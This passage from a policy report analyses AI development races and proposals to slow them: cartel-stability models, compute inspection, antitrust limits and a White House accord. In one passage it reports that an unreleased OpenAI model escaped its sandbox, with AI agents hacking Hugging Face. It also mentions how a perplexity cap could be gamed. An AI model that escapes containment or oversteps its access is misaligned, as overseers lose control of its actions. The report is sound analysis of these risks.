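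GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human one, but similar averages can come from different behaviour. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games followed just three. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of what both people and Claude Sonnet 5 did. For GPT-5-nano the best predictor was its position in the race, and for two Gemini models it was the level of risk.

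A model can also choose a move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail on Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, the story around the game affected the model's choices if P meant safe, but not if Q did. The study is therefore evidence of how these models respond to a particular prompt, but little evidence of how an AI company or people would behave.

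Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies, which the human study did not. Neither the number of competitors nor falling behind had a consistent effect on how often the models played unsafe. With no personality specified, GPT-5-nano played unsafe in 20 per cent of decisions when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last. When the prompt described its company's executive as fond of risk, it played unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent).

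These results don't contradict the theory that more rivals mean more danger, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. The companies share a fixed total benefit each round, and safe development has a fixed cost. If everyone plays safe, each company earns 1 point a round when there are two companies, earns nothing when there are four, and loses 0.2 points when there are five. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of more rivals from the effect of lower payoffs.

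### From two rivals to a crowd

Most of these models and experiments describe deliberate races, in which each player knows who its rivals are and usually sees what they do. With only two players, each controls half of what happens, so a player that slows down can make a visible difference, and the other can reward or punish it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the threat to race forever if someone breaks the agreement sustains pacing because only one rival could have done so. Among a thousand small developers, carrying out that threat would also punish everyone who had kept the agreement, and probably nobody would notice the violation.

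Having many developers can be dangerous even without rivalry. If Gan's formula held for 100 developers and there were no prize, each would accept a month's delay only if it cut the hazard by at least 25 per cent a month. Under a common rule, a cut of 0.25 per cent a month would be enough. The thresholds differ because each developer acting alone would ignore 99 per cent of the danger it added, an externality like the camera phone's harm to privacy.

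Fixing the number of players also excludes newcomers, who might fill the space a restrained group gives up, as drivers do on Schelling's crowded roads. A two-player contest can't show whether that would happen, because it has no third firm to enter and no customers to switch to it.

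## How much of AI development is an arms race and how much a market race

American politicians in both parties describe AI as a race against China, but most of the money comes from companies trying to win customers. Which description fits depends on the part of the industry, so the four questions from the opening section need separate answers for armed forces, frontier developers, the open-weight developers that follow them, and the many firms that build products on either kind of model.

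### Who is paying

Companies pay for most AI development, whereas the British and German governments paid for every dreadnought. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. Much of this went on data centres and chips.

The table compares the companies' plans with those of the American military. The military figures come from the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) and Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The last two rows probably overlap.

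| | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Capital investment by the four companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion | More than $515 billion spent by the end of September |
| Main US defence bill, fiscal year 2027 | $1,073 billion | A Senate committee's recommendation |
| US military technology and autonomy, fiscal year 2027 | $102.5 billion | A one-time request |
| US autonomous warfare office, fiscal year 2027 | $54.6 billion, up from $0.2 billion | A request |

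The four companies expect to invest about 13 times what the Pentagon requested for its autonomous warfare office. That is also about two-thirds of the main defence bill, which covers pay and ammunition too. These comparisons are rough, because Amazon's investment includes warehouses, and the military requests cover drones and logistics as well as AI. Even if only half of the companies' investment were for AI, that half would still be more than six times the request for the office.

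Much of the military money may never arrive. Most of the office's budget depended on a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by a simple majority. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) calls this a bet. Beinart (2026), in *Coons*, reports that by late November the top Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel thought Congress had run out of time to pass such a bill. The Senate's regular defence bill would replace nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion requested through reconciliation, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. Freedberg (2026), in *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying he is willing to give up some traditional weapons for cheap autonomous ones.

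In June 2026 President Trump ordered the government and the armed forces to adopt AI faster. The $87.6 billion emergency budget request that followed included no money specifically for AI software. Lackey (2026) adds in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the war with Iran had drained the accounts that usually pay for it. Lackey discloses working for a company that sells such software.

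The companies say they are spending to meet demand. Amazon told investors that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028, and Fitzgerald found no mentions of superintelligence in Amazon's or Google's earnings calls. Executives would naturally stress sales to shareholders, so this is weak evidence of what drives them. Over the past year the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell by 70 per cent. They might be spending so far ahead of their income because they are confident of demand or afraid of being left behind.

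### How the race story spread in Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* begins the story in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause America to fall behind Chinese competitors.

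In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. President Biden's government restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Two years later the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests of powerful models. The website warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

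People have used the idea of an AI race with China to support opposite policies. Biden's officials wanted to win by keeping chips from China. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and argued for selling chips to China so that its AI would depend on them. Anthropic has called for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls such controls misguided.

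Good evidence shows that companies used the race story to resist regulation and win contracts. This explains why the story spread, but the story could still be true, just as German shipyards profited from a naval race that was real. Not everyone who promoted the story wanted lighter rules, and some supporters of the chip controls were worried about the dangers of AGI itself. Transformer discloses that its main funder had also funded two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's policy.

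### Is there a lasting prize?

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes several officials who believe the race is real. Vice President JD Vance fears that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, considers moving too slowly a greater risk than AI whose goals do not quite match those of its users. Such statements rest on the idea that AI good enough to improve itself could put the first country to build it permanently ahead. *AI Diplomacy in a Divided World* (Kennedy, 2025) adds that Chinese law makes companies share sensitive information with the state, and that China uses civilian technology to build up its armed forces. If so, the Pentagon has reason to worry even about a purely commercial Chinese lead.

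The law professors Arbel and Tokson reply that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing. Knowledge also spreads, so a leader that hurries can speed up its rivals. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines have lasted for decades, because factories and practical skill are harder to copy than ideas. They also argue that an early lead in AI products brings little lasting advantage, because customers switch easily.

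Their answer on self-improvement is less convincing. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow the leader, so that rivals catch up once their own systems start improving themselves. But suppose AI speeds up research tenfold once it reaches a certain level, and one country gets there six months before the other. In those six months it makes five years' worth of progress at the old speed. The second country then speeds up too and stays six months behind, but six months now equals five years of research at the old speed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the first stages of this process may already be visible, because AI now does so much of the programming in AI development.

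Even so, a five-year advantage would become permanent only if the leader used it to disable its rival. Arbel and Tokson argue that officials who speak of winning should admit this. They are right, but the incentive to race remains, because a government that would never attack may still fear that its rival would. This is the security dilemma Jervis described.

A lead of a few months is worth much less to an army today. Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that a model can take more than a year to get approval for classified American military work. Planners of the recent operations against Iran reportedly used a model that was 20 months old.

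*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a Cambridge University anthology, questions the arms race comparison. In one of its essays, the Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), the economist Diane Coyle treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that can raise productivity across the whole economy, as electricity did. In her view, the leading companies are in something close to a zero-sum fight for market share, and people wrongly project that fight onto the companies' countries. The comparison harms other countries because it suggests they must choose a side, when they would do better to find out which foreign suppliers they depend on.

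Coyle is probably right about most uses of AI, but governments can still race over one use of a general-purpose technology. Steam power, for example, ran factories and railways, but it also drove the dreadnoughts that governments raced to build.

### What the two governments are doing

China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. According to Transformer, it is mostly about spreading AI through existing industries. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI, and it has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

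Published plans would not reveal a secret programme, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. China's chip policy is more informative, though it can be read in two ways. After the United States allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China, Beijing required companies to get approval before buying them, and Graylin reports that by spring 2026 apparently none had been sold. A government in a hurry to reach AGI would presumably have let its developers buy the chips, but one preparing for a long contest might refuse so that its own chipmakers could grow.

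American conduct is inconsistent too. Rendall and colleagues point out that a government intent on beating China to superintelligence would hardly keep loosening its chip controls. The two countries are competing over chips, supply chains and technical standards, as Zhang (2026) argued before the Trump–Xi summit. But this contest is broader and slower than a sprint to AGI.

Graylin compares AI competition between the United States and China to a stag hunt, in which the United States pursues superintelligence (the stag) alone while China pursues practical uses of AI (the hares). The analogy is imperfect because a lone hunter can't catch a stag, whereas Graylin gives no reason why one country couldn't build superintelligence alone. Still, if the two countries do want different things, they are not in the race that Washington describes.

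### How a market race could become an arms race

Suppose officials in one country wrongly believe that another is racing for AGI, so they restrict its supply of chips and fund their own developers. The other government concludes that AGI must be important and that its rival is trying to stop it from getting there, so it starts its own programme, which makes the original belief true. Arbel and Tokson call such a belief a *hyperstition*, and Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the Cambridge contributors share the worry. In Richardson's terms, the chip controls would also add to the other country's grievance.

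Some of this has happened. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) describes how China responded to American chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers need, and by setting up a $47.5 billion fund for its chip industry. But this was the third such fund in a decade, so China had wanted its own chips before the 2022 controls. There is also anecdotal evidence about AI policy. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the opening line of Trump's AI plan, which declares a race for "global dominance", made it very hard to argue for safeguards in China.

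Export controls also affect the market directly. They limited Chinese developers' computing power but gave Chinese chipmakers customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Beijing has added to this demand by pressing leading developers to adapt their models to domestic chips before release. As sales grow, the chipmakers should learn to produce more cheaply, although Graylin puts Chinese chip technology one to two generations behind the best. Phenomenal World (2025) considers the controls at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. This is hard to test because nobody knows what Chinese developers would have done with all the Nvidia chips they wanted.

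Government purchases can create companies that benefit from rivalry between countries. The Pentagon's yearly request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. During this period the software company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and the data company Scale AI won one worth $249 million. The heads of both companies had urged the government to spend more on AI to counter its rivals. The effect on the wider market is still small, since Lackey reports that defence technology start-ups receive less than 1 per cent of the Pentagon's contract spending. An order for $54.6 billion of autonomous systems would make the effect much larger.

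### Which race each layer is in

| | Who pays, and who the customers are | Named rival? | Prize for being first? | Can a few parties bind everyone? | Slower if one stopped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Military systems** | Taxpayers pay; armed forces are the customers | Yes | Possibly large in a war | For the most advanced systems | Somewhat |
| **Frontier developers** | Investors and customers pay; businesses and consumers are the customers | Yes, mainly other companies | Modest so far, perhaps huge later | Yes, until followers catch up | Slightly |
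| **Open-weight followers** | Investors, parent companies and the Chinese state pay; many users pay nothing | Partly | Small | Beijing might, for new models | Hardly |
| **Product firms** | Their own customers pay | Seldom | Usually small | No | No |

Military AI is a deliberate arms race. The Senate Appropriations Committee justifies spending on it by citing the threat from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Because there are four named rivals, American spending would fall less if China stopped than it would if China were the only rival. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so either government could overestimate the other's effort, as the United States did with Soviet missiles during the "missile gap".

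Frontier developers are deliberately racing one another, and growing demand is pushing them in the same direction. All four companies that Fitzgerald follows raised their 2026 investment plans between January and October. They may have been reacting to each other, but rising demand could have produced the same pattern, just as Smith argued that military budgets can rise together for domestic reasons. If one developer stopped, its customers could go elsewhere, and in Gan's model the remaining two would slow down only partly. National rivalry is secondary for now, though it gives the companies political arguments and a military customer. The judgement about national rivalry is the most likely to go out of date, because if either government decided that self-improving AI was close, it could fund its developers or take control of them, and the companies' race would become one between states.

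The open-weight followers are mainly in a market race. According to Graylin, Alibaba published its models to win customers for its cloud business, DeepSeek to attract researchers, and MiniMax to get programmers to build on its work. Z.ai earns over 60 per cent of its revenue from businesses that run its models on their own computers, and MiniMax earns about 70 per cent from sales abroad. The state support that the House committees described is compatible with these commercial motives. If Alibaba stopped publishing models, its competitors would probably fill the gap. If Beijing ordered all of them to stop, far fewer new models would appear, but people could keep using the ones they had already downloaded. It is unclear whether Beijing would want to do this.

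Product firms are in an emergent race. Developers have made more than 180,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models, and few of them were probably thinking about a national rival. No single firm's departure would change the pace. The firms' combined effect on the speed of frontier development is less clear. Their payments, and the future payments investors expect from them, are the main commercial justification for the new data centres. With free cash flow falling so quickly, a long slump in demand would probably slow frontier development more than any one developer's withdrawal would.

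## Agreements to slow AI among a few companies or states

A slump in demand would force every frontier AI developer to slow down at once. In 2026 the heads of several of these companies asked for a deliberate slowdown. An agreement among the companies that build the most capable AI is at least imaginable because there are so few of them. Economists who study cartels, groups of competitors that agree to raise prices or hold back output, have worked out how a cartel's size affects its chances of success.

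### How many firms can keep a limit

Suppose n equal firms agree to a limit and split the profit from it, so each gets 1/n of that profit every period. A firm that breaks the limit takes the whole profit for one period. The others then find out, and nobody profits from the agreement again. If a firm weighs each period at δ times the one before, keeping the limit is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) and breaking it is worth 1. The limit therefore holds only if

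δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Two firms need a δ of at least 0.5, five need 0.8 and twenty need 0.95. A firm that cheats in a group of two doubles its profit for one period and gives up half the joint profit afterwards, while a firm that cheats in a group of twenty multiplies its profit by twenty and gives up only a twentieth.

Hidden cheating raises all these thresholds. If ψ is again the chance that others detect a breach, the condition becomes δ ≥ (n − 1)/(n − 1 + ψ).

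| Number of firms | Others always detect a breach | Half the time | One time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

A period here is the time between a breach and the others' response. If firms discount future profits by 15 per cent a year and eventually detect every breach, a limit can hold when detection takes up to five years with two firms, 19 months with five, and about four months with twenty.

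These times assume that the competition goes on forever, and they would be shorter if it could end. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance each year that one developer wins for good. A gain a year from now then counts only 0.43 times as much as the same gain today, which is too little for even two firms to keep the limit if a breach takes a year to detect. If they can detect it within three months, δ is 0.81, which is enough for five firms but not six.

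Real firms are also unequal. A firm with a share s of the joint profit needs a δ of at least 1 − s to keep to the agreement, so a firm with 5 per cent needs 0.95, even if the agreement has few members. A limit that freezes every firm's position is therefore hardest on the firms that are behind. The leaders could let them catch up to the limit, but would then lose their lead.

New entrants also make a limit harder to keep. Five firms with a δ of 0.85 can keep one, but if two more join, all seven need a δ of 0.86. A newcomer that stays outside the agreement is a bigger problem. It is already racing, so the members can't deter it by threatening to race.

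The cartel model's exact numbers are probably too pessimistic, because a developer that broke a limit on AI would not win every customer at once, and all the developers would benefit from avoiding a disaster. The model is a better guide to how quickly an agreement becomes harder to keep as the group grows.

### What companies have achieved by slowing down alone

*Unilateral restraint* means slowing down or adding safeguards when nothing binds rivals to do the same. Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited this decision.

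Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's updated safety framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under such a clause, one developer's weak safeguards can lead another to weaken its own.

Anthropic still favored a slowdown in June 2026. *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development* (Pigman, 2026) reported that the company suggested a worldwide slowdown would "likely be a good thing", but warned that if only one company stopped, its rivals would race ahead. A company that simply did not want to stop would make the same statement.

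Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons: the escape, in which AI agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at hacking.

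By 11 September OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra. Customers used it so heavily that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still hoped that rivals would join a voluntary pause. OpenAI later said it had also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost". The pauses may have made OpenAI's models safer, but there is little sign that they slowed anyone else.

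Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks good practices spread between companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. He says other companies then become much more interested in those practices. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works best for the leading company, although being ahead also speeds up the field.

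The best support for Amodei's argument comes from practices that barely slow a company down. Anthropic committed on its own to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and by Amodei's account the White House later urged the whole industry to take similar steps. In late November, OpenAI published a measure of its models' progress that it had kept secret, and Anthropic published its own figures within two weeks. Slowing down itself probably spreads less well. In Gan's model, one lab's example slowed the other two only partly.

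### From a letter to an accord

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, had earlier worked out how developers could stop together:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses some of its research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. They study the danger and add precautions.
5. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

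This scheme can be voluntary, contractual, supervised by a shared auditor or required by law. Nobody put it into practice across the industry, but most of the proposals of 2026 include part of it.

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter later had 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

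In a comment alongside the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing a system before the government got involved. The letter is good evidence that many people inside the race would prefer a slower one, but weaker evidence about the companies, because the employees gave up little by signing and did not commit their employers to anything.

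In September Amodei published an essay proposing that companies admit embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Martin, of the Council on Foreign Relations, reports in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within a day. Martin also notes that shares in AI companies fell that week, and that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public. Even an executive who sincerely wanted restraint therefore had a strong financial reason not to be the first to slow down.

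Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objected to letting the industry regulate itself while Amodei's own company was winning the race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the White House's objection, which was that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

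On 29 September President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed a voluntary accord. According to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company would put robust controls in place, have an independent auditor check whether they worked, and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law later.

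Trump called the accord "morally binding". It does not limit speed or capability, and the companies were already taking, or had promised to take, some of the steps in it. But auditors with access to every signatory's internal operations would make a later limit easier to check, if they are independent of the companies that pay them.

### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

In November, Amodei went further and outlined American legislation. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and let the government block risky training. It would also slow AI that improves itself by making any model much stronger than its predecessors wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next one. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

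Such a wait would matter little while each generation of AI takes many months to build, but it could matter a lot if the pace accelerates. Suppose the next generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations would then take about a year. If no work on the next model could begin during the wait, nine waits of 60 to 90 days would extend the total to between 30 and 39 months, while nine waits of 14 days would extend it to only 16 months.

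*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says Amodei's proposals met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Their proposal resembles pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms keep level with safety research.

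Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out what the proposal leaves open.

| | Who would be bound | What it would limit | Who would check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | None |
| White House accord, September | The companies that signed | Nothing; it covers safety controls | Outside auditors and board committees | None |
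| Amodei's outline, November | Frontier developers, by law | Self-improvement and the pace of the frontier | Outside testers and embedded evaluators | The government could block training |
| OpenAI's limits, November | Developers that agree | Capability relative to people | Not stated | Not stated |

### Measuring what a limit applies to

OpenAI suggested measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model assigns a probability p to each token that comes next in the text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. If a model gave the correct token a probability of one in eight every time, its perplexity would be 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

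An advantage of the perplexity score is that every developer can calculate it on the same text before a model has learned to do any particular job. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a member of METR, a group that evaluates AI, who considers the score a much better basis for pacing AI development than computing power, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the company's scores gave competitors a clearer picture of its position.

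Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but doubted that perplexity could serve as a limit. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity measures a model after the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, developers teach the model to solve problems, write code and behave as they want. A limit on perplexity would not restrict this stage, and he expects companies would put more effort into it. He also considers perplexity easy to game.

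Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Across 19 open-weight reasoning models released over 18 months, scores on Epoch AI's capability index rose by 6.9 points a year when perplexity was held fixed, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. Progress under such a limit would therefore continue at about half its original speed at least, with an uncertainty range of 35 to 75 per cent.

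Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models. It may also understate how much progress would escape a limit on the first stage of training, because the developers in his data were free to improve both stages. Under such a limit, they would probably work harder on the second. Developers could also cheat easily. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity however capable it was.

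A limit would probably need several measures, so that a developer could not evade it by neglecting one. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These measures are more directly related to the danger that worries the companies, but they are harder for outsiders to calculate, so they depend on evaluators inside the companies.

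### When a safety agreement is also a cartel

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise by the leading developers to hold back better products would look much like an agreement to restrict output, and good intentions might not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public by encouraging cheap, careless engineering.

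On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). American courts generally protect competitors who jointly ask the government for a law, and executives can hold the same opinion without having agreed on anything. The companies would face more legal risk if they privately agreed on a date or a limit.

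Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. They may both be right about different kinds of cooperation. Companies can tell each other how a model escaped without delaying any product or making it worse, but a shared limit on capability restricts competition by design.

In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. The department's answer could settle the easy cases but would not stop private customers from suing.

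One argument against an exemption is that it would protect the companies already ahead. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports a similar fear about safety rules, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers and security teams to handle complicated certification that start-ups and open-source developers lack. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026).

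It is reasonable to suspect that companies agreeing to slow AI are acting as a cartel. The two firms in the patent race earned more by planning together, but the discovery came later. A cartel would therefore want a slower pace even if AI were perfectly safe. But a limit that applied only to the most capable models would let smaller developers catch up, so it would be a poor way for the leaders to protect themselves. A certification requirement for all developers, or an agreement that also covered prices and customers, would deserve much more suspicion. An exemption from competition law would be safer if it covered only a stated limit, expired on a fixed date and let officials attend the talks.

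### How states could check each other

An agreement among companies alone cannot answer Bessent's objection about China. An agreement between states would need a limit that each could observe in the other's territory, just as the superpowers used satellites to count each other's missile silos. Public releases are easy to observe, but developers use new models internally first, so inspectors would also have to monitor training.

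Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Satellite images can reveal data centres of that size, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less computing than many outsiders assumed. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so about 29,000 of them could finish such a run in 100 days. The largest data centres hold many times that number, so their operators could hide a forbidden run among legitimate work.

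Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check whether developers are following rules on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model being trained, and developers would keep records that let an inspector confirm how they had trained it. Governments would track the supply of chips so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

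Inspectors would need to check only a small random sample of the declared chips. Suppose a country has declared three million, and 1 per cent of them are working on a forbidden model. If inspectors check 300 at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of these. The sample would miss any chips in an undeclared building, so tracking the supply of chips matters at least as much as inspecting them.

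Better algorithms would make the inspectors' task harder every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 4,800 next year and 800 the year after. A limit on computing would have to keep falling, and inspectors would have to look for ever smaller runs, so hardware checks are useful mainly for a slowdown of a few years.

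Inspectors inside a laboratory could see more, but they could also take secrets back to their own countries. That fear helped end the attempt to add inspectors to the biological weapons treaty. Evaluators from neutral countries might be more acceptable. Altman has suggested an American-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries and companies, and those that refused its standards could lose access to frontier models and markets. Members could then punish a breach without resuming the race, though the threat is weaker against a country with good models of its own.

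Each government must also be able to restrain its own companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that American officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The American government can therefore hold back a finished model, but it has not yet shown that it can stop a company from training one.

Agreeing on terms may be a bigger obstacle than inspection. If the United States and China both froze their AI at its present level, China would stay behind. With a common ceiling, China could catch up, but the United States would lose its lead. Beijing would also be hard to persuade to accept Amodei's plan to coordinate with China while keeping chips from it, because it might see the plan as an attempt to keep China in second place permanently. The two governments have started with a much smaller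 step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

### How long the leaders could hold back

If the leading American companies agreed on a limit, open-weight developers would still be only about four to ten months behind, depending on the measure. The table assumes a six-month lag and shows how long the followers would take to catch up. It gives each group's pace relative to its own pace before the agreement.

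| | Followers keep their pace | Followers slow to three-quarters | Followers slow to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leaders stop** | 6 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| **Leaders slow to half** | 12 months | 24 months | Never |

The second row is close to what Ivanov's estimate implies for a limit on perplexity. The followers would probably slow down somewhat, because they depend partly on the leaders' work. The leaders' most advanced models may also be further ahead than their public ones, which would add some time. A limit among the leaders alone might therefore last about a year before somebody outside it caught up, and perhaps two if the leaders kept moving slowly. Even a year would be valuable, because in Gan's model a delay of at most 12 months made a catastrophe much less likely, although the rule in that model bound everyone.

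The agreement could also collapse before the followers caught up. A leader that expects the limit to end in month twelve has little to lose by breaking it in month eleven, and rivals who foresee this may break it in month ten. The leaders could reduce this risk by agreeing that the limit ends only when an outside evaluator finds a follower within, say, two months of reaching it. To make the agreement last much longer, they would need the followers to join, and most of the strongest followers are in China.

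## Rules that bind a whole market

An agreement to slow down binds only those who join it. A government can impose a *common rule*, a limit or duty that binds every company selling in its territory, whether or not the company agreed to it. A careful firm there then no longer loses customers to a careless one.

| Instrument | What changes for a firm |
|---|---|
| **Product standard** | It can't win sales by leaving out a safeguard |
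| **Ban** | It has to find a substitute, but so do its rivals |
| **Tax** | It pays for each unit of harm; officials set the price and firms decide the amount |
| **Tradable permits** | It needs a permit for each unit; officials set the total and trading decides the price |
| **Liability** | It pays for harm after an accident |
| **Insurance** | It pays for risk in advance, through its premium |
| **Control of a chokepoint** | It can't get something it needs |

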